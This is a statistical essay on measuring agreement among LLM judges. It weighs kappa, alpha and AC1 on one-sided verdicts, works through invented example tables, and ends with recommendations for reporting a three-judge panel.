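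Krippendorff replied in 2013 that most of these discoveries came from "strange, almost conspiratorial uses of language", a remark quoted in *We Agreed to Measure Agreement* (2018), a rejoinder to him. Tone aside, the quota argument has a good answer. If we randomly shuffle each judge's verdicts in the one-sided pair (three for B and 97 for A) across the prompts, the two judges will match on 94.18 prompts on average. Kappa compares the actual matches with this average, and the comparison is valid whether or not anybody guessed. Kraemer also derived kappa from raters who simply make mistakes at a certain rate. The quota argument is therefore a good reason not to read 0.31 as the share of genuine verdicts, but it doesn't make the comparison with shuffled verdicts wrong.

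Feng and Zhao (2016), in *Do Not Force Agreement*, raise a harder problem for kappa's defenders. People guess more when a task is hard, so an estimate of chance agreement ought to rise with difficulty. In an experiment and a simulation that they cite, alpha's estimate fell as the task got harder, while AC1's rose. To see how this can happen, suppose A is really better on 95 per cent of prompts, and two judges either know the answer or guess.

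| How the judges decide | Share of verdicts for A | Matches that involve a guess | Chance term in pi | Chance term in AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They always know | 95% | 0 | 0.905 | 0.095 |
| They guess on half the prompts, with a fair coin | 72.5% | 0.375 | 0.601 | 0.399 |
| They guess on half the prompts, choosing A 95% of the time | 95% | 0.679 | 0.905 | 0.095 |

When judges guess by coin toss, their verdicts move towards an even split, which lowers the chance term in pi (and alpha) just as guessing becomes common. AC1's chance term rises instead and ends up close to the true figure. In the last row, the judges guess just as often, but neither term changes. Gwet acknowledges that an unsure rater may not choose the categories with equal probability. The last row is probably the better model for an LLM judge that passes an answer whenever it finds nothing wrong, and in that row AC1's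 chance term leaves out nearly all the lucky matches.

### Two doctors and a rare disease

Krippendorff's 2013 reply also takes up one of Zhao, Liu and Deng's examples. Two doctors test the same 1,000 people for a rare disease. Each finds one case, but in different people, so they agree about 998 and disagree about two. Kappa is −0.001 and alpha is −0.0005. Gwet (2013), in *The Paradoxes of Agreement Coefficients*, quotes Krippendorff's verdict that such a test is "totally unreliable" and that a value of zero is justified, because the doctors never agreed that anyone had the disease.

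When verdicts don't vary, they give no evidence that the raters can tell the categories apart. Competent doctors screening for a rare disease would agree on hundreds of negative diagnoses, but so would doctors who sent nearly everyone home without examining them.

Gwet was "outraged" by the argument. Gwet answers that a coefficient of agreement has to be high if raters strongly agree, and that a statistician who gets a low one shouldn't change the subject to the quality of the test. Gwet also reverses the example, making the disease so common that each doctor finds only one healthy person in 1,000, again not the same person. The coefficients are still about zero, which Gwet takes as proof that they provide little information about the test.

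This second argument is weak because Gwet assumes that the 998 shared diagnoses are correct. Doctors who diagnosed nearly everyone out of habit would produce the same table. Healthy people are now the rare case, and the doctors have again failed to agree on who is healthy.

Gwet argues more convincingly that detecting a rare condition is a separate problem, which needs a different kind of study and a different statistic, the odds ratio. For two raters, this is the number of cases both call positive times the number both call negative, divided by the number only the first calls positive times the number only the second calls positive. It is 1 for raters whose verdicts are unrelated and about 24 for the one-sided pair. For Krippendorff's doctors it is (0 × 998)/(1 × 1), or 0, the lowest possible value. So for detection, Gwet's preferred statistic is as unfavourable to the doctors as alpha is.

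But "totally unreliable" is too strong. If one person in 1,000 has the disease, a random sample of 1,000 will include no patient with it 37 per cent of the time. Both positives would then be false alarms, at a rate of one in 1,000 for each doctor, and the sample couldn't show whether either doctor would recognise a real case. If both doctors had marked one of the other 998 patients positive, kappa would have been 0.50 and the odds ratio 997. The principle about variation supports the more modest conclusion that these results give no reason to trust the test and very little reason to condemn it.

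Krippendorff had proposed a check for whether data contain enough information for a reliability test. Feng and Zhao reply that the paradox persists in data that pass the check, and they are right that a shortage of data can't explain every low figure. If the one-sided pair judged 100,000 prompts at the same rates, they would jointly prefer B on 1,000 of them and split on 4,000. Their kappa would still be 0.31. A shortage of data could hardly explain that, so the low value would be a well-established fact about the judges' B verdicts.

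A larger set doesn't always help, though. AgreeStat, Gwet's firm, points out that the largest possible variance of Fleiss' kappa doesn't shrink to zero as the number of items grows. A set can be very large and still have the rare verdict on only one or two items, as the doctors' did.

### What "reliability" refers to

Part of the dispute is over what "reliability" means. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, defines it as the ability to rely on something, here the data that coders generate. Feng and Zhao define it as the coders' ability to give consistent results. They point out that Krippendorff once treated reliability and agreement as synonyms, and in 2011 described alpha as a coefficient "developed to measure the agreement among observers, coders, judges, and raters". *We Agreed to Measure Agreement* argues that Krippendorff's redefinition of reliability disqualifies alpha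 as a measure of agreement.

Whether people can rely on a set of verdicts depends on how they plan to use it. A company that only wants to know which of two models to give its users may be able to rely on verdicts with an alpha of 0.31, while an engineer who needs a list of the winner's failures may not. The complaint about consistency may be fair, but it doesn't settle how to read a low alpha, and Krippendorff's definition doesn't rule out all one-sided data.

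Accepting Feng and Zhao's definition would not make AC1 the natural choice either. If the aim is only to report how often the judges gave the same verdict, observed agreement does that without a model of guessing. Feng and Zhao defend its use for easy tasks, where they found it correlated above 0.9 with AC1 and Bennett's S.

### Vach and Gerke against AC1

In 2005, Werner Vach argued that kappa's dependence on prevalence is not a defect, and Vach and Gerke (2023) repeat the reasoning in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*. Two raters who each say "yes" to half the items could disagree on all of them, so 80 per cent agreement is a good result. Two raters who each say "yes" to 90 per cent of the items can disagree on at most 20 per cent, which happens when they never say "no" to the same item, so 80 per cent agreement is their worst possible result. Any reasonable measure therefore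 has to take account of prevalence as well as agreement.

Gwet himself calls some dependence on prevalence inevitable, since even observed agreement changes with the mix of items when raters recognise one category better than the other. The disagreement is about the direction of that dependence. If observed agreement stays fixed as verdicts become more one-sided, kappa falls and AC1 rises.

Vach and Gerke calculate both kappa and AC1 for the raters with the worst possible agreement. Kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76, which counts as substantial on the Landis–Koch scale. The range of possible AC1 values is even narrower for two judges who each prefer A on 97 per cent of prompts. If they never both chose B on the same prompt, their agreement would be the worst possible and their AC1 would still be 0.94, so every possible value lies between 0.94 and 1. The one-sided pair, who both chose B on one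 prompt in 100, have an AC1 of 0.96.

Gwet's 2013 rule is that raters who mostly agree should get a high score. The 0.76 is acceptable under that rule, since the raters gave the same verdict on four items in five. Vach and Gerke want a score that shows whether one rater's verdict is related to the other's. AC1 fails their test because it can be high even when the verdicts are unrelated, as when it gives 0.90 to two judges who ignore the items.

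They also find it counterintuitive that AC1 compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. For two categories, its chance term, 2p(1 − p), is the rate at which two independent raters with the same habits would disagree. Gwet's derivation partly addresses this objection: the term is meant to estimate how often a guess produces a match, and it equals the expected disagreement only because of how Gwet estimates the amount of guessing. With three or more categories the two differ, because Gwet divides the expected disagreement by the number of categories minus one. The objection to the label "chance agreement" is therefore less serious than the objection to the values that AC1 gives unrelated raters.

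Vach and Gerke have a stronger case when they discount Gwet's simulations, because Gwet defined "true" reliability in them using the same model that led to AC1. That criticism doesn't fully apply to Zhao and colleagues' 2022 experiment, because real people did the guessing, but its ranking of the coefficients also depends partly on how it defines true reliability.

The choice between kappa and AC1 matters more in practice now that AC1 is more popular. Vach and Gerke count 160 citations of Gwet's 2008 paper in 2021, up from three in 2010. They mention a letter to a medical journal that criticised researchers for using kappa instead of AC1, and describe such pressure as an attempt at "whitewashing the deficits of binary assessment rules". They object to meta-analyses that average the two coefficients, and to Landis–Koch labels for AC1, as Geijer and colleagues later did for radiology. But they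 suggest AC1 might supplement kappa if somebody worked out a separate scale for interpreting it.

### A model that wins 97 per cent of comparisons

The two camps are easier to reconcile with an example. Suppose the one-sided pair judge 1,000 prompts at their usual rates. Both prefer A on 950 prompts and B on ten. They split on the other 40, with each judge choosing B on 20 of those. AC1 is still 0.96 and kappa is still 0.31.

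Someone who only wants to know whether A is the better model can largely ignore the kappa. Each judge preferred A on 97 per cent of prompts. A would still win 95 per cent if every prompt they disagreed on were counted for B, so their disagreement can't change the result. The agreement that matters for this claim is how often one judge prefers A when the other does, which is 98 per cent of the time.

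A low kappa still has some relevance here, because a habit shared by the judges could also produce a 97 per cent win rate. In a pairwise comparison with randomised positions, that habit would have to be a preference for something in A's answers, such as their length or style. A pass-or-fail judge can pass everything regardless of what the answers contain. A kappa near zero is therefore more worrying for a 97 per cent pass rate than for a 97 per cent win rate.

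The position is different for an engineer who wants to find the prompts on which A loses. Each judge gives the engineer a list of 30, and only ten prompts are on both lists. The kappa of 0.31 is a fair warning that something is wrong with the lists, but it doesn't show what. At least two very different explanations fit the verdicts exactly, even if the judges are equally skilled and make their mistakes independently:

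| | Few losses, many false alarms | Many losses, most of them missed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that A really loses | 10 | 90 |
| Losses that each judge recognises | 98% | 33% |
| Wins that each judge recognises | 98% | 100% |
| Real losses among one judge's 30 B verdicts | About 10 | 30 |
| Real losses among the 950 prompts that both gave to A | About 0 | 40 |

The judges in the first column are excellent by ordinary standards, and Gwet's complaint about kappa seems justified. Yet two thirds of their B verdicts are wrong, because each judge gets 2 per cent of A's 990 wins wrong, which is about 20 prompts and twice the number of real losses. Krippendorff's warning about treating patients on the basis of such results is justified too. The two views don't contradict each other, because the judges can be accurate overall while a single judge's verdict for B is still a poor reason to think that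 A lost.

In the second column every B verdict is correct, but each judge misses 60 of the 90 losses. The engineer could act on the lists with confidence, but they are far from complete.

Coefficients cannot distinguish the two explanations, because every coefficient is calculated from the same table of verdicts, but reading some of the prompts can. If the first explanation is right, most of the 40 splits will be wins for A, and a check of 100 prompts that both judges gave to A should find no losses. If the second is right, all the splits will be losses for A, and the check should find about four more.

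The choice also affects A's win rate, which the judges put at 97 per cent. The true rate is 99 per cent in the first case and 91 per cent in the second. Grimmer, King and Superti (2015), in *The Unreliability of Measures of Intercoder Reliability*, describe how researchers using human coders refine their procedure until agreement reaches an arbitrary threshold, then settle the remaining disagreements arbitrarily and ignore them. They warn that this can severely bias the resulting estimates. Here, an AC1 of 0.96 would meet almost any threshold in both cases. The error would not change which model wins, but it would matter to anyone counting failures, because the judges report three times the real number in the first case and a third of it in the second.

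### Adding prompts that the winner loses

If one-sided data contain too little variation, a researcher can add prompts with the rare outcome. Suppose A is known to lose half the prompts in a second set, and the judges recognise wins and losses at the same rates as before. Kappa then separates the two explanations, rising to 0.92 if the judges were raising false alarms and falling to 0.20 if they were missing most losses. AC1 separates them less sharply, at 0.92 and 0.69 respectively.

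The enriched set can thus show whether judges recognise losses, which the original verdicts did not. A small set is enough, because out of 50 known losses, a judge would recognise about 49 under the first explanation and about 17 under the second.

By Gwet's formula, however, kappa rises from 0.31 to 0.92 only because the share of real losses has gone from 1 per cent to half, so the 0.92 doesn't describe the judges' verdicts on the original prompts. A verdict for B is right 98 per cent of the time on the enriched set but still only a third of the time on the original prompts, and the engineer's list is no better than it was.

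The two recognition rates do carry over. If a judge recognises 98 per cent of losses and 98 per cent of wins, and A loses ten prompts in 1,000, the judge's list of losses will contain about ten real losses and 20 false alarms. A researcher can repeat the calculation for any other share of losses, which makes the recognition rates from an enriched set more useful than its kappa.

Results from a sample with added losses carry over only if those losses resemble the natural ones. Researchers may be tempted to add blatant failures because they are easy to find or write, but judges will recognise these more often than subtle ones. The same doubt applies to the safety-criteria study, where the judges agreed well on refusals that were mostly stock phrases.

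The source of the extra prompts also matters, because letting one of the judges pick them may not raise kappa. If the set combines the 30 prompts that the first judge gave to B with 30 chosen at random from the rest, the second judge would prefer B on ten of the first group and, on average, on fewer than one of the second. The first judge's verdicts now divide evenly, but Cohen's kappa is still 0.31. Kappa here is the difference between how often the second judge chooses B when the first judge chose B and how often it does so when the first judge did not, and selecting on the first judge's verdicts leaves both rates unchanged. (Chen and colleagues' kappa for heart failure did rise under this kind of selection, because the charts recorded the condition more often than the codes did.) Under the second explanation, a set drawn mainly from the judges' own B verdicts would also include few of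 the 40 losses that both of them missed. Finding those losses requires outside evidence, such as expert readers or prompts written so that A's answer is certain to be wrong.

### Mistakes that the judges share

All these calculations assume that the judges make their mistakes independently. If they do, the ten prompts that both judges gave to B are nearly all real losses, even in the case with many false alarms, because two judges would rarely raise the same false alarm. But if both judges favor longer answers, they may well raise the same false alarms, and the prompts they agree on could be the least trustworthy on the list.

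Suppose two judges compare A and B on 1,000 prompts, and A's answer is worse on 100 of them. On 70 of those 100, A's answer is also longer, and both judges prefer it for its length. They judge every other prompt correctly, so both choose A on the same 970 prompts and B on the other 30. Kappa, alpha, PABAK and AC1 all equal 1, as does agreement on each verdict separately. However, the panel puts A's win rate at 97 per cent when it is 90, and it finds only 30 of A's 100 losses.

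Enriching this set wouldn't change any of the coefficients, because the judges would miss the same 70 per cent of the added losses and still agree perfectly. The researcher would discover the failure only by comparing their verdicts with the known answers. So neither Krippendorff's demand for variation nor Gwet's correction for guessing protects against a shared bias.

Adding judges helps little when their errors are correlated. In the standard formula for correlated votes, n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r are equivalent to n/[1 + (n − 1)r] independent votes. Kohli's panel of nine judges was equivalent to only about 2.2, which by this formula implies a correlation of about 0.39. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that panel above 2.6 votes.

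## How medicine, content analysis and AI research report agreement

A published kappa of 0.31 can mean that the judges disagreed on 4 per cent of items or on more than a third. Readers can tell which only if the paper also reports the observed agreement or the verdict rates, and fields differ in whether they ask for these.

### Medicine

Kottner and colleagues published the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS) in 2011. The *GRRAS checklist for reporting of studies of reliability and agreement* (2021) has 15 items, including how the researchers sampled their cases, how much experience the raters had and whether they worked independently. Item 13 is to report estimates of both reliability and agreement, with their statistical uncertainty. No item specifies a coefficient or covers how the ratings were divided between the categories.

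GRRAS defines reliability as the ability to tell cases apart and agreement as the degree to which ratings are identical. For yes-or-no verdicts, a paper that follows item 13 should therefore report something like kappa as well as observed agreement (Po). With both figures, a reader can work out how one-sided the verdicts were. The one-sided pair of judges, who both chose A on 95 of 100 prompts and both chose B on one, have a Po of 0.96 and a kappa of 0.31. Dividing 1 − Po (0.04) by 1 − kappa (0.69) gives the disagreement expected by chance, 0.058, which means that about 97 per cent of verdicts fell in one category. Few readers will do this calculation, and it doesn't show which category that was.

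Byrt, Bishop and Carlin separated the effects of prevalence and bias in 1993 and advised researchers to report an index of each alongside kappa. This works well for two raters, because readers can use the three numbers to work out the share of items in each of the table's four cells. A panel of three judges has three pairs and would need nine numbers, so a table of how the votes split is shorter and easier to read.

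An update of GRRAS is under way. *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies* (Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to review the methods literature in health, psychology and education before the new guideline is written. The review will exclude data on the reliability of automated systems, so the new guideline may contain little about LLM judges, although its definitions would apply to them.

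*Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* (de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues, 2013) gives the most direct medical advice on one-sided verdicts. It starts from a study in which rheumatologists judged from pairs of X-rays whether joint damage had progressed in 46 patients. Observed agreement was higher when the doctors saw the X-rays in chronological order, but kappa was higher when the order was random. The study hadn't published its counts, so de Vet and colleagues made up two tables to show how this can happen.

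| Order of the X-rays | Both see progression | Both see none | Splits | Observed agreement | Kappa | Agreement on progression | Agreement on no progression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | 33 | 5 | 8 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| Random | 13 | 25 | 8 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

De Vet and colleagues call observed agreement an absolute measure and kappa a relative one, and explain the difference with weighing scales. An error of half a kilogram hardly matters for adults, who weigh from 50 to over 100 kilograms, but it makes the scales useless for newborn babies, whose weights vary much less. A doctor with one patient wants to know how likely a colleague is to reach the same diagnosis, which calls for an absolute measure. De Vet and colleagues recommend specific agreement, calculated separately for each diagnosis. They would keep kappa for questions about whether a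 test can distinguish between patients in a given population.

This advice departs from kappa less than the title suggests. De Vet and colleagues point out that specific agreement also changes with prevalence, and in both tables its two values add up to almost exactly 1 plus kappa. But the two values have separate meanings, which kappa merges into one number. Reporting them separately lets a reader see that neither order of X-rays is better on both.

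The doctors see progression in 80 per cent of patients in one table and 37 per cent in the other, a difference that no measure of agreement shows. If the order of the images changes the diagnosis that much, this matters more than the difference between the kappas, and readers would notice it only if a paper reported the verdict rates.

In radiology, Geijer and colleagues suggest that researchers may report two or more indicators for a more robust assessment, and say these "should point in the same direction". This advice fails on one-sided data. For the one-sided pair, kappa is 0.31 and AC1 is 0.96. The gap is a sign that one verdict dominates, not of a calculation error. Researchers may also be tempted to quote the higher figure and call it "almost perfect" on the Landis–Koch scale, which Geijer and colleagues warn against for AC1.

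### Content analysis

Content analysis has stricter standards. Analysts are supposed to report reliability separately for every variable, such as an article's topic or tone, because a good average can hide a variable that coders coded inconsistently. Hayes and Krippendorff also require that coders work independently, using the same instructions, and that the items they all code be a random sample of the material being studied, or close to one.

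Hayes and Krippendorff also estimate the probability that the true alpha is below the researcher's minimum. In their example, five people rated how 40 newspaper articles portrayed a candidate's chances, on a scale from sure loser to likely winner. Alpha was 0.76, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.71 to 0.81. The estimated probability that the true alpha was below 0.70 was about 1 per cent, and the probability that it was below 0.80 was 95 per cent. These probabilities are more informative than saying only that 0.76 is above 0.70 and below 0.80. They dismiss the usual test of whether agreement is better than chance as irrelevant, because agreement can be much better than chance when the data are still too poor to use.

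Thresholds that work in one field may not work in another. Reidsma and Carletta (2008) questioned whether the 0.8 cutoff suits computational linguistics, where researchers use coded data in a completely different way from the content analysts of the 1970s.

Practice has fallen well short of these rules. Klaus Krippendorff's *Reliability in Content Analysis* (2004) discusses a survey by Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken of 200 content analyses published between 1994 and 1998. Researchers reported some assessment of reliability in 69 per cent of them, but only 41 per cent gave it for each variable. Riffe, Lacy and Fico later found that researchers reported reliability in 74 per cent of 80 analyses published in one leading journal between 1998 and 2004. These surveys are old, and these percentages don't show how many papers also gave the distribution of the codes.

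Two of the field's requirements are hard to meet together when a category is rare. Hayes and Krippendorff ask for a random sample, and Krippendorff elsewhere asks for one large enough to represent the diversity of the material. If a category applies to 1 per cent of items, a researcher needs 299 random items for a 95 per cent chance of including even one, and about 1,570 for the same chance of including ten. Most reliability samples are far smaller. A researcher who can't use a larger sample can add a second one rich in the rare category, but should report the second sample's coefficient separately, since kappa and alpha depend on the mix of items.

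Over-representing a rare category is safer in coder training, because no one calculates an agreement coefficient from the training material. Coders are unlikely to recognise a category if they have never seen an example of it. The worked examples in an LLM judge's prompt serve the same purpose as training, so they should include the rare verdict.

Krippendorff requires that others be able to repeat any training, which for LLM judges means publishing the prompt. He also warns that coders who discuss the instructions or settle doubtful cases by consensus will agree more than independent coders would. The same applies to panels in which the models debate before they vote, so their agreement can't be compared with that of judges who never saw each other's answers.

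### What the audit of LLM-judge papers found

Rao and Callison-Burch looked at how 24 papers on LLM judges reported agreement. By their main classification, 11 deal with graded scores, seven with pairwise comparisons, three with yes-or-no verdicts, two with panels and one with a mixture of tasks. Which statistic a paper reported mostly depended on the type of verdict. Papers on graded scores tended to report several correlations, and papers on pairwise comparisons reported agreement or win rates.

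They found that the papers mainly left out the information needed to interpret those statistics. Besides ties, the papers differed in how they handled refusals, unusable outputs and "cannot assess" verdicts. Some left them out and others counted them as ordinary verdicts, usually without explaining why. Rao and Callison-Burch show that this choice changes the result. On one invented table of 100 verdicts, Cohen's kappa is 0.42 if a researcher drops the "cannot assess" verdicts, 0.39 if they count as fails and 0.37 if they form a third category.

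The effect can be much larger when fails are rare. If a judge fails two answers in 100 and can't assess another eight, counting those eight as fails raises the fail rate from 2% to 10%, and most of the recorded fails then reflect the judge's uncertainty.

The audit is less informative about one-sided verdicts than its checklist is. Its published table lists each paper's type of verdict and its statistics, but not whether the paper gave verdict rates or a full table of counts. The table mentions kappa or alpha for only one of the 24 papers, but Verga and colleagues' paper on panels, also in the audit, reported kappa too. Of the 24 papers, 21 date from 2023 or 2024. Recent authors more often report kappa together with a coefficient that stays high, as Peters and colleagues and Brackin did for their panels. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models* (Young, Gabtraupov and colleagues, 2026)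 likewise uses kappa and AC1 for two people who rated 89 models.

One of Rao and Callison-Burch's eleven closing recommendations is to publish the confusion matrix, which for yes-or-no verdicts is the two-by-two table of the judge's verdicts against the human labels. This takes no extra work, since the researcher has already counted the cells, and it shows whether a judge is too strict or too lenient. A panel without human labels has no confusion matrix, and the nearest equivalents are the table of vote splits and each judge's verdict rate.

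Another is to mark a criterion "not available" and give the counts when the labels or the judge's verdicts never vary, instead of dropping the criterion or entering a 0 or a 1. Entering a 1 inflated the averages published by van Nuenen and Sachdeva and by Wongpakaran and colleagues.

They also advise choosing one coefficient for a panel, because Fleiss' kappa and alpha are almost the same number. One is enough if the paper also gives the pairwise values or the verdict rates. *Pitfalls in the use of kappa when interpreting agreement between multiple raters* (2014), a physiotherapy study, found that the panel-wide kappa was close to the average over pairs of therapists and could hide pairs with more extreme values.

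### How pooling hides a weak criterion

In Rao and Callison-Burch's example of a rubric with one common and one rare criterion, the pooled figure is even more misleading than they suggest. Suppose that the judge and the humans use each verdict equally often and that both criteria apply to every answer.

| | First criterion | Second criterion | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of "met" verdicts | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.425 |
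| Disagreement expected by chance | 0.320 | 0.095 | 0.489 |
| Actual disagreement | 0.032 | 0.076 | 0.054 |
| Kappa | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.89 |

Rao and Callison-Burch put the pooled kappa near 0.85 and say that the first criterion dominates it. With equal verdict rates it is 0.89, mainly because pooling creates variation that neither criterion has on its own. Knowing which criterion a verdict belongs to makes the verdict fairly easy to predict, and the pooled kappa counts this as agreement about the answers.

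If the judge ignored the answers on the second criterion and said "met" at random 5 per cent of the time, disagreement on that criterion would rise to 0.095. Judging on that criterion would have gone from weak to worthless, but the pooled kappa would fall by only two hundredths, to 0.87, and no reader would notice the change.

The plain average of the two kappas, 0.55, reflects the second criterion but doesn't describe agreement on either one. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend reporting the pooled value, the average and a value for whole answers when a rubric has more than a handful of criteria. The content analysts' older rule of reporting a figure for each criterion is better here, because it would show the 0.2 at once. Specific agreement would also show that when the judge marks an answer as meeting the second criterion, the human label matches only 24 per cent of the time.

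### Is accuracy with kappa enough?

Rao and Callison-Burch also recommend reporting accuracy together with a measure that accounts for how often each verdict is given, preferably Cohen's kappa. This helps identify a judge that fails everything, but it doesn't distinguish between missing a rare verdict and giving it wrongly.

A judge grades 100 answers, ten of which are bad. It fails five of the bad ones and passes everything else, so its accuracy is 0.95 and its kappa is 0.64. A second judge grades another 100 answers, five of which are bad. It fails all five, along with five good ones, and its accuracy and kappa are the same as the first judge's. The first judge misses half the bad answers and the second misses none, but half the answers the second fails are good.

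If readers also know that 10 per cent of the first set was bad, they can calculate all four cells from accuracy and kappa. This fails only when exactly half the answers are bad. Pairing accuracy with kappa is therefore good advice for one-sided data if the paper also reports the prevalence of bad answers, though printing the four counts would save readers the calculation.

For a panel without known answers, the equivalent measures are observed agreement and kappa. A reader can infer from the one-sided pair's values, 0.96 and 0.31, that verdicts were lopsided and that the judges often disagreed about the rare verdict, but not that the whole pattern depends on a single prompt where both judges chose B.

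### How uncertain the figure is

Researchers usually use the bootstrap to get a confidence interval for kappa or alpha, and the interval depends on what they resample. In *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016) recommend resampling whole items, each with all its raters' verdicts. Hayes and Krippendorff's procedure instead resamples pairs of verdicts, ignoring that several pairs come from the same item, and holds the disagreement expected by chance fixed.

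In simulations with 100 items, Zapf and colleagues found that the 95 per cent intervals from that procedure contained the true alpha only about 60 per cent of the time. Resampling whole items brought this close to 95 per cent. The standard formula for an interval around Fleiss' kappa also did badly, even with up to 1,000 items. Hayes and Krippendorff were right to ask for probabilities in their newspaper example, but the ones they got probably overstate the certainty.

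When an LLM judge uses a rubric, misreading an answer may lead it to get several criteria wrong at once, so Rao and Callison-Burch advise resampling answers rather than individual decisions. With 100 answers, five criteria each and a correlation of 0.5 between decisions on the same answer, the 500 decisions carry about as much information as 167 independent ones.

Zapf and colleagues' simulations don't show how well the item bootstrap works on very one-sided verdicts, because they varied the category probabilities only between 0.1 and 0.5 and used true coefficients of at least 0.40. Resampling can't produce a kind of item that the sample lacks, which is why Young and Moody's intervals for their one-sided collections were so narrow.

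So a report should state how many items received any minority verdict. In the one-sided pair, five prompts did, and both judges chose B on one of them. If those five are a random sample of such prompts, the 95 per cent interval for the share on which both judges choose B runs from below 1 per cent to 72 per cent, which puts agreement on B between 0.01 and 0.83. With 1,000 prompts at the same rates, 50 would receive a minority verdict and both judges would choose B on ten of them, narrowing the interval for agreement on B to between 0.18 and 0.50. Adding another 1,000 prompts on which both judges chose A would not narrow it further.

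Even if no item in a sample receives a minority verdict from the whole panel, such items may still exist. If there are none among 100 items, the 95 per cent upper limit on their true share is about 3 per cent, and this limit falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of items.

### A model report for a three-judge panel

The following counts are invented. Three LLM judges compare answers from models A and B on 500 prompts, with no ties allowed. A's answer comes first on a random half of the prompts.

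| Votes for A | Votes for B | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 450 |
| 2 | 1 | 32 |
| 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 0 | 3 | 10 |

The second table describes the judges individually.

| | Verdicts for B | Prompts on which only this judge chose B | Verdicts for the answer shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 19 (3.8%) | 4 | 49% |
| Judge 2 | 21 (4.2%) | 6 | 51% |
| Judge 3 | 38 (7.6%) | 22 | 50% |

All the agreement figures can be calculated from the vote splits. The panel was unanimous on 460 prompts, so observed agreement (Po) is 0.92 + 0.08/3, or 0.947. B received 78 of the 1,500 verdicts, or 5.2 per cent, so chance agreement is 0.901 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.46. Alpha is the same to two decimals, so the report omits it.

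| Line of the report | Value | The question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Vote splits | 450, 32, 8 and 10 | Could the disputed prompts change the winner? |
| Each judge's rate of B verdicts | 3.8%, 4.2% and 7.6% | Does one judge have a different standard? |
| Observed agreement | 0.947 | How often do two judges give the same verdict? |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.46, interval about 0.3 to 0.6 | Do the judges agree on which prompts A loses, beyond what their verdict rates would produce? |
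| AC1, two categories | 0.94; 0.89 if the judges ignored the answers | How does the panel compare with others that report AC1? |
| Agreement on A | 0.97 | If one judge prefers A, how likely is another to do so? |
| Agreement on B | 0.49 | If one judge prefers B, how likely is another to do so? |
| Prompts with any B verdict | 50, of which 18 have two or more | How much evidence is there about A's losses? |

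Someone choosing between the models mostly needs the first line. A wins 482 of the 500 prompts by majority vote, and would still win 450 if every disputed prompt went to B. An engineer looking for A's failures should start with the last two lines. When one judge prefers B on a prompt, another judge has about an even chance of agreeing, and B won only 18 prompts by majority vote.

Part of the disagreement arises because Judge 3 chose B about twice as often as the others. It cast 22 of the 32 lone votes for B. Cohen's kappa is 0.58 between the first two judges, and 0.43 and 0.41 when each is compared with Judge 3. Judge 3 may be detecting losses that the others miss or raising false alarms. The quickest way to find out would be to read the 22 prompts where only Judge 3 chose B. Reading a random sample of the 450 unanimous prompts would show whether all three judges are missing losses.

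AC1 is the easiest line to leave out, since anyone with the vote splits can calculate it. It mainly helps readers compare results with other papers, and the value for judges who ignore the answers keeps readers from overrating 0.94. The column for the answer shown first rules out a strong preference for either position, which would be hidden if verdicts were recorded by model.

An abstract has no room for three tables, but it could report that the judges preferred A on 92 to 96 per cent of 500 prompts, and that when one judge preferred B, another agreed 49 per cent of the time.
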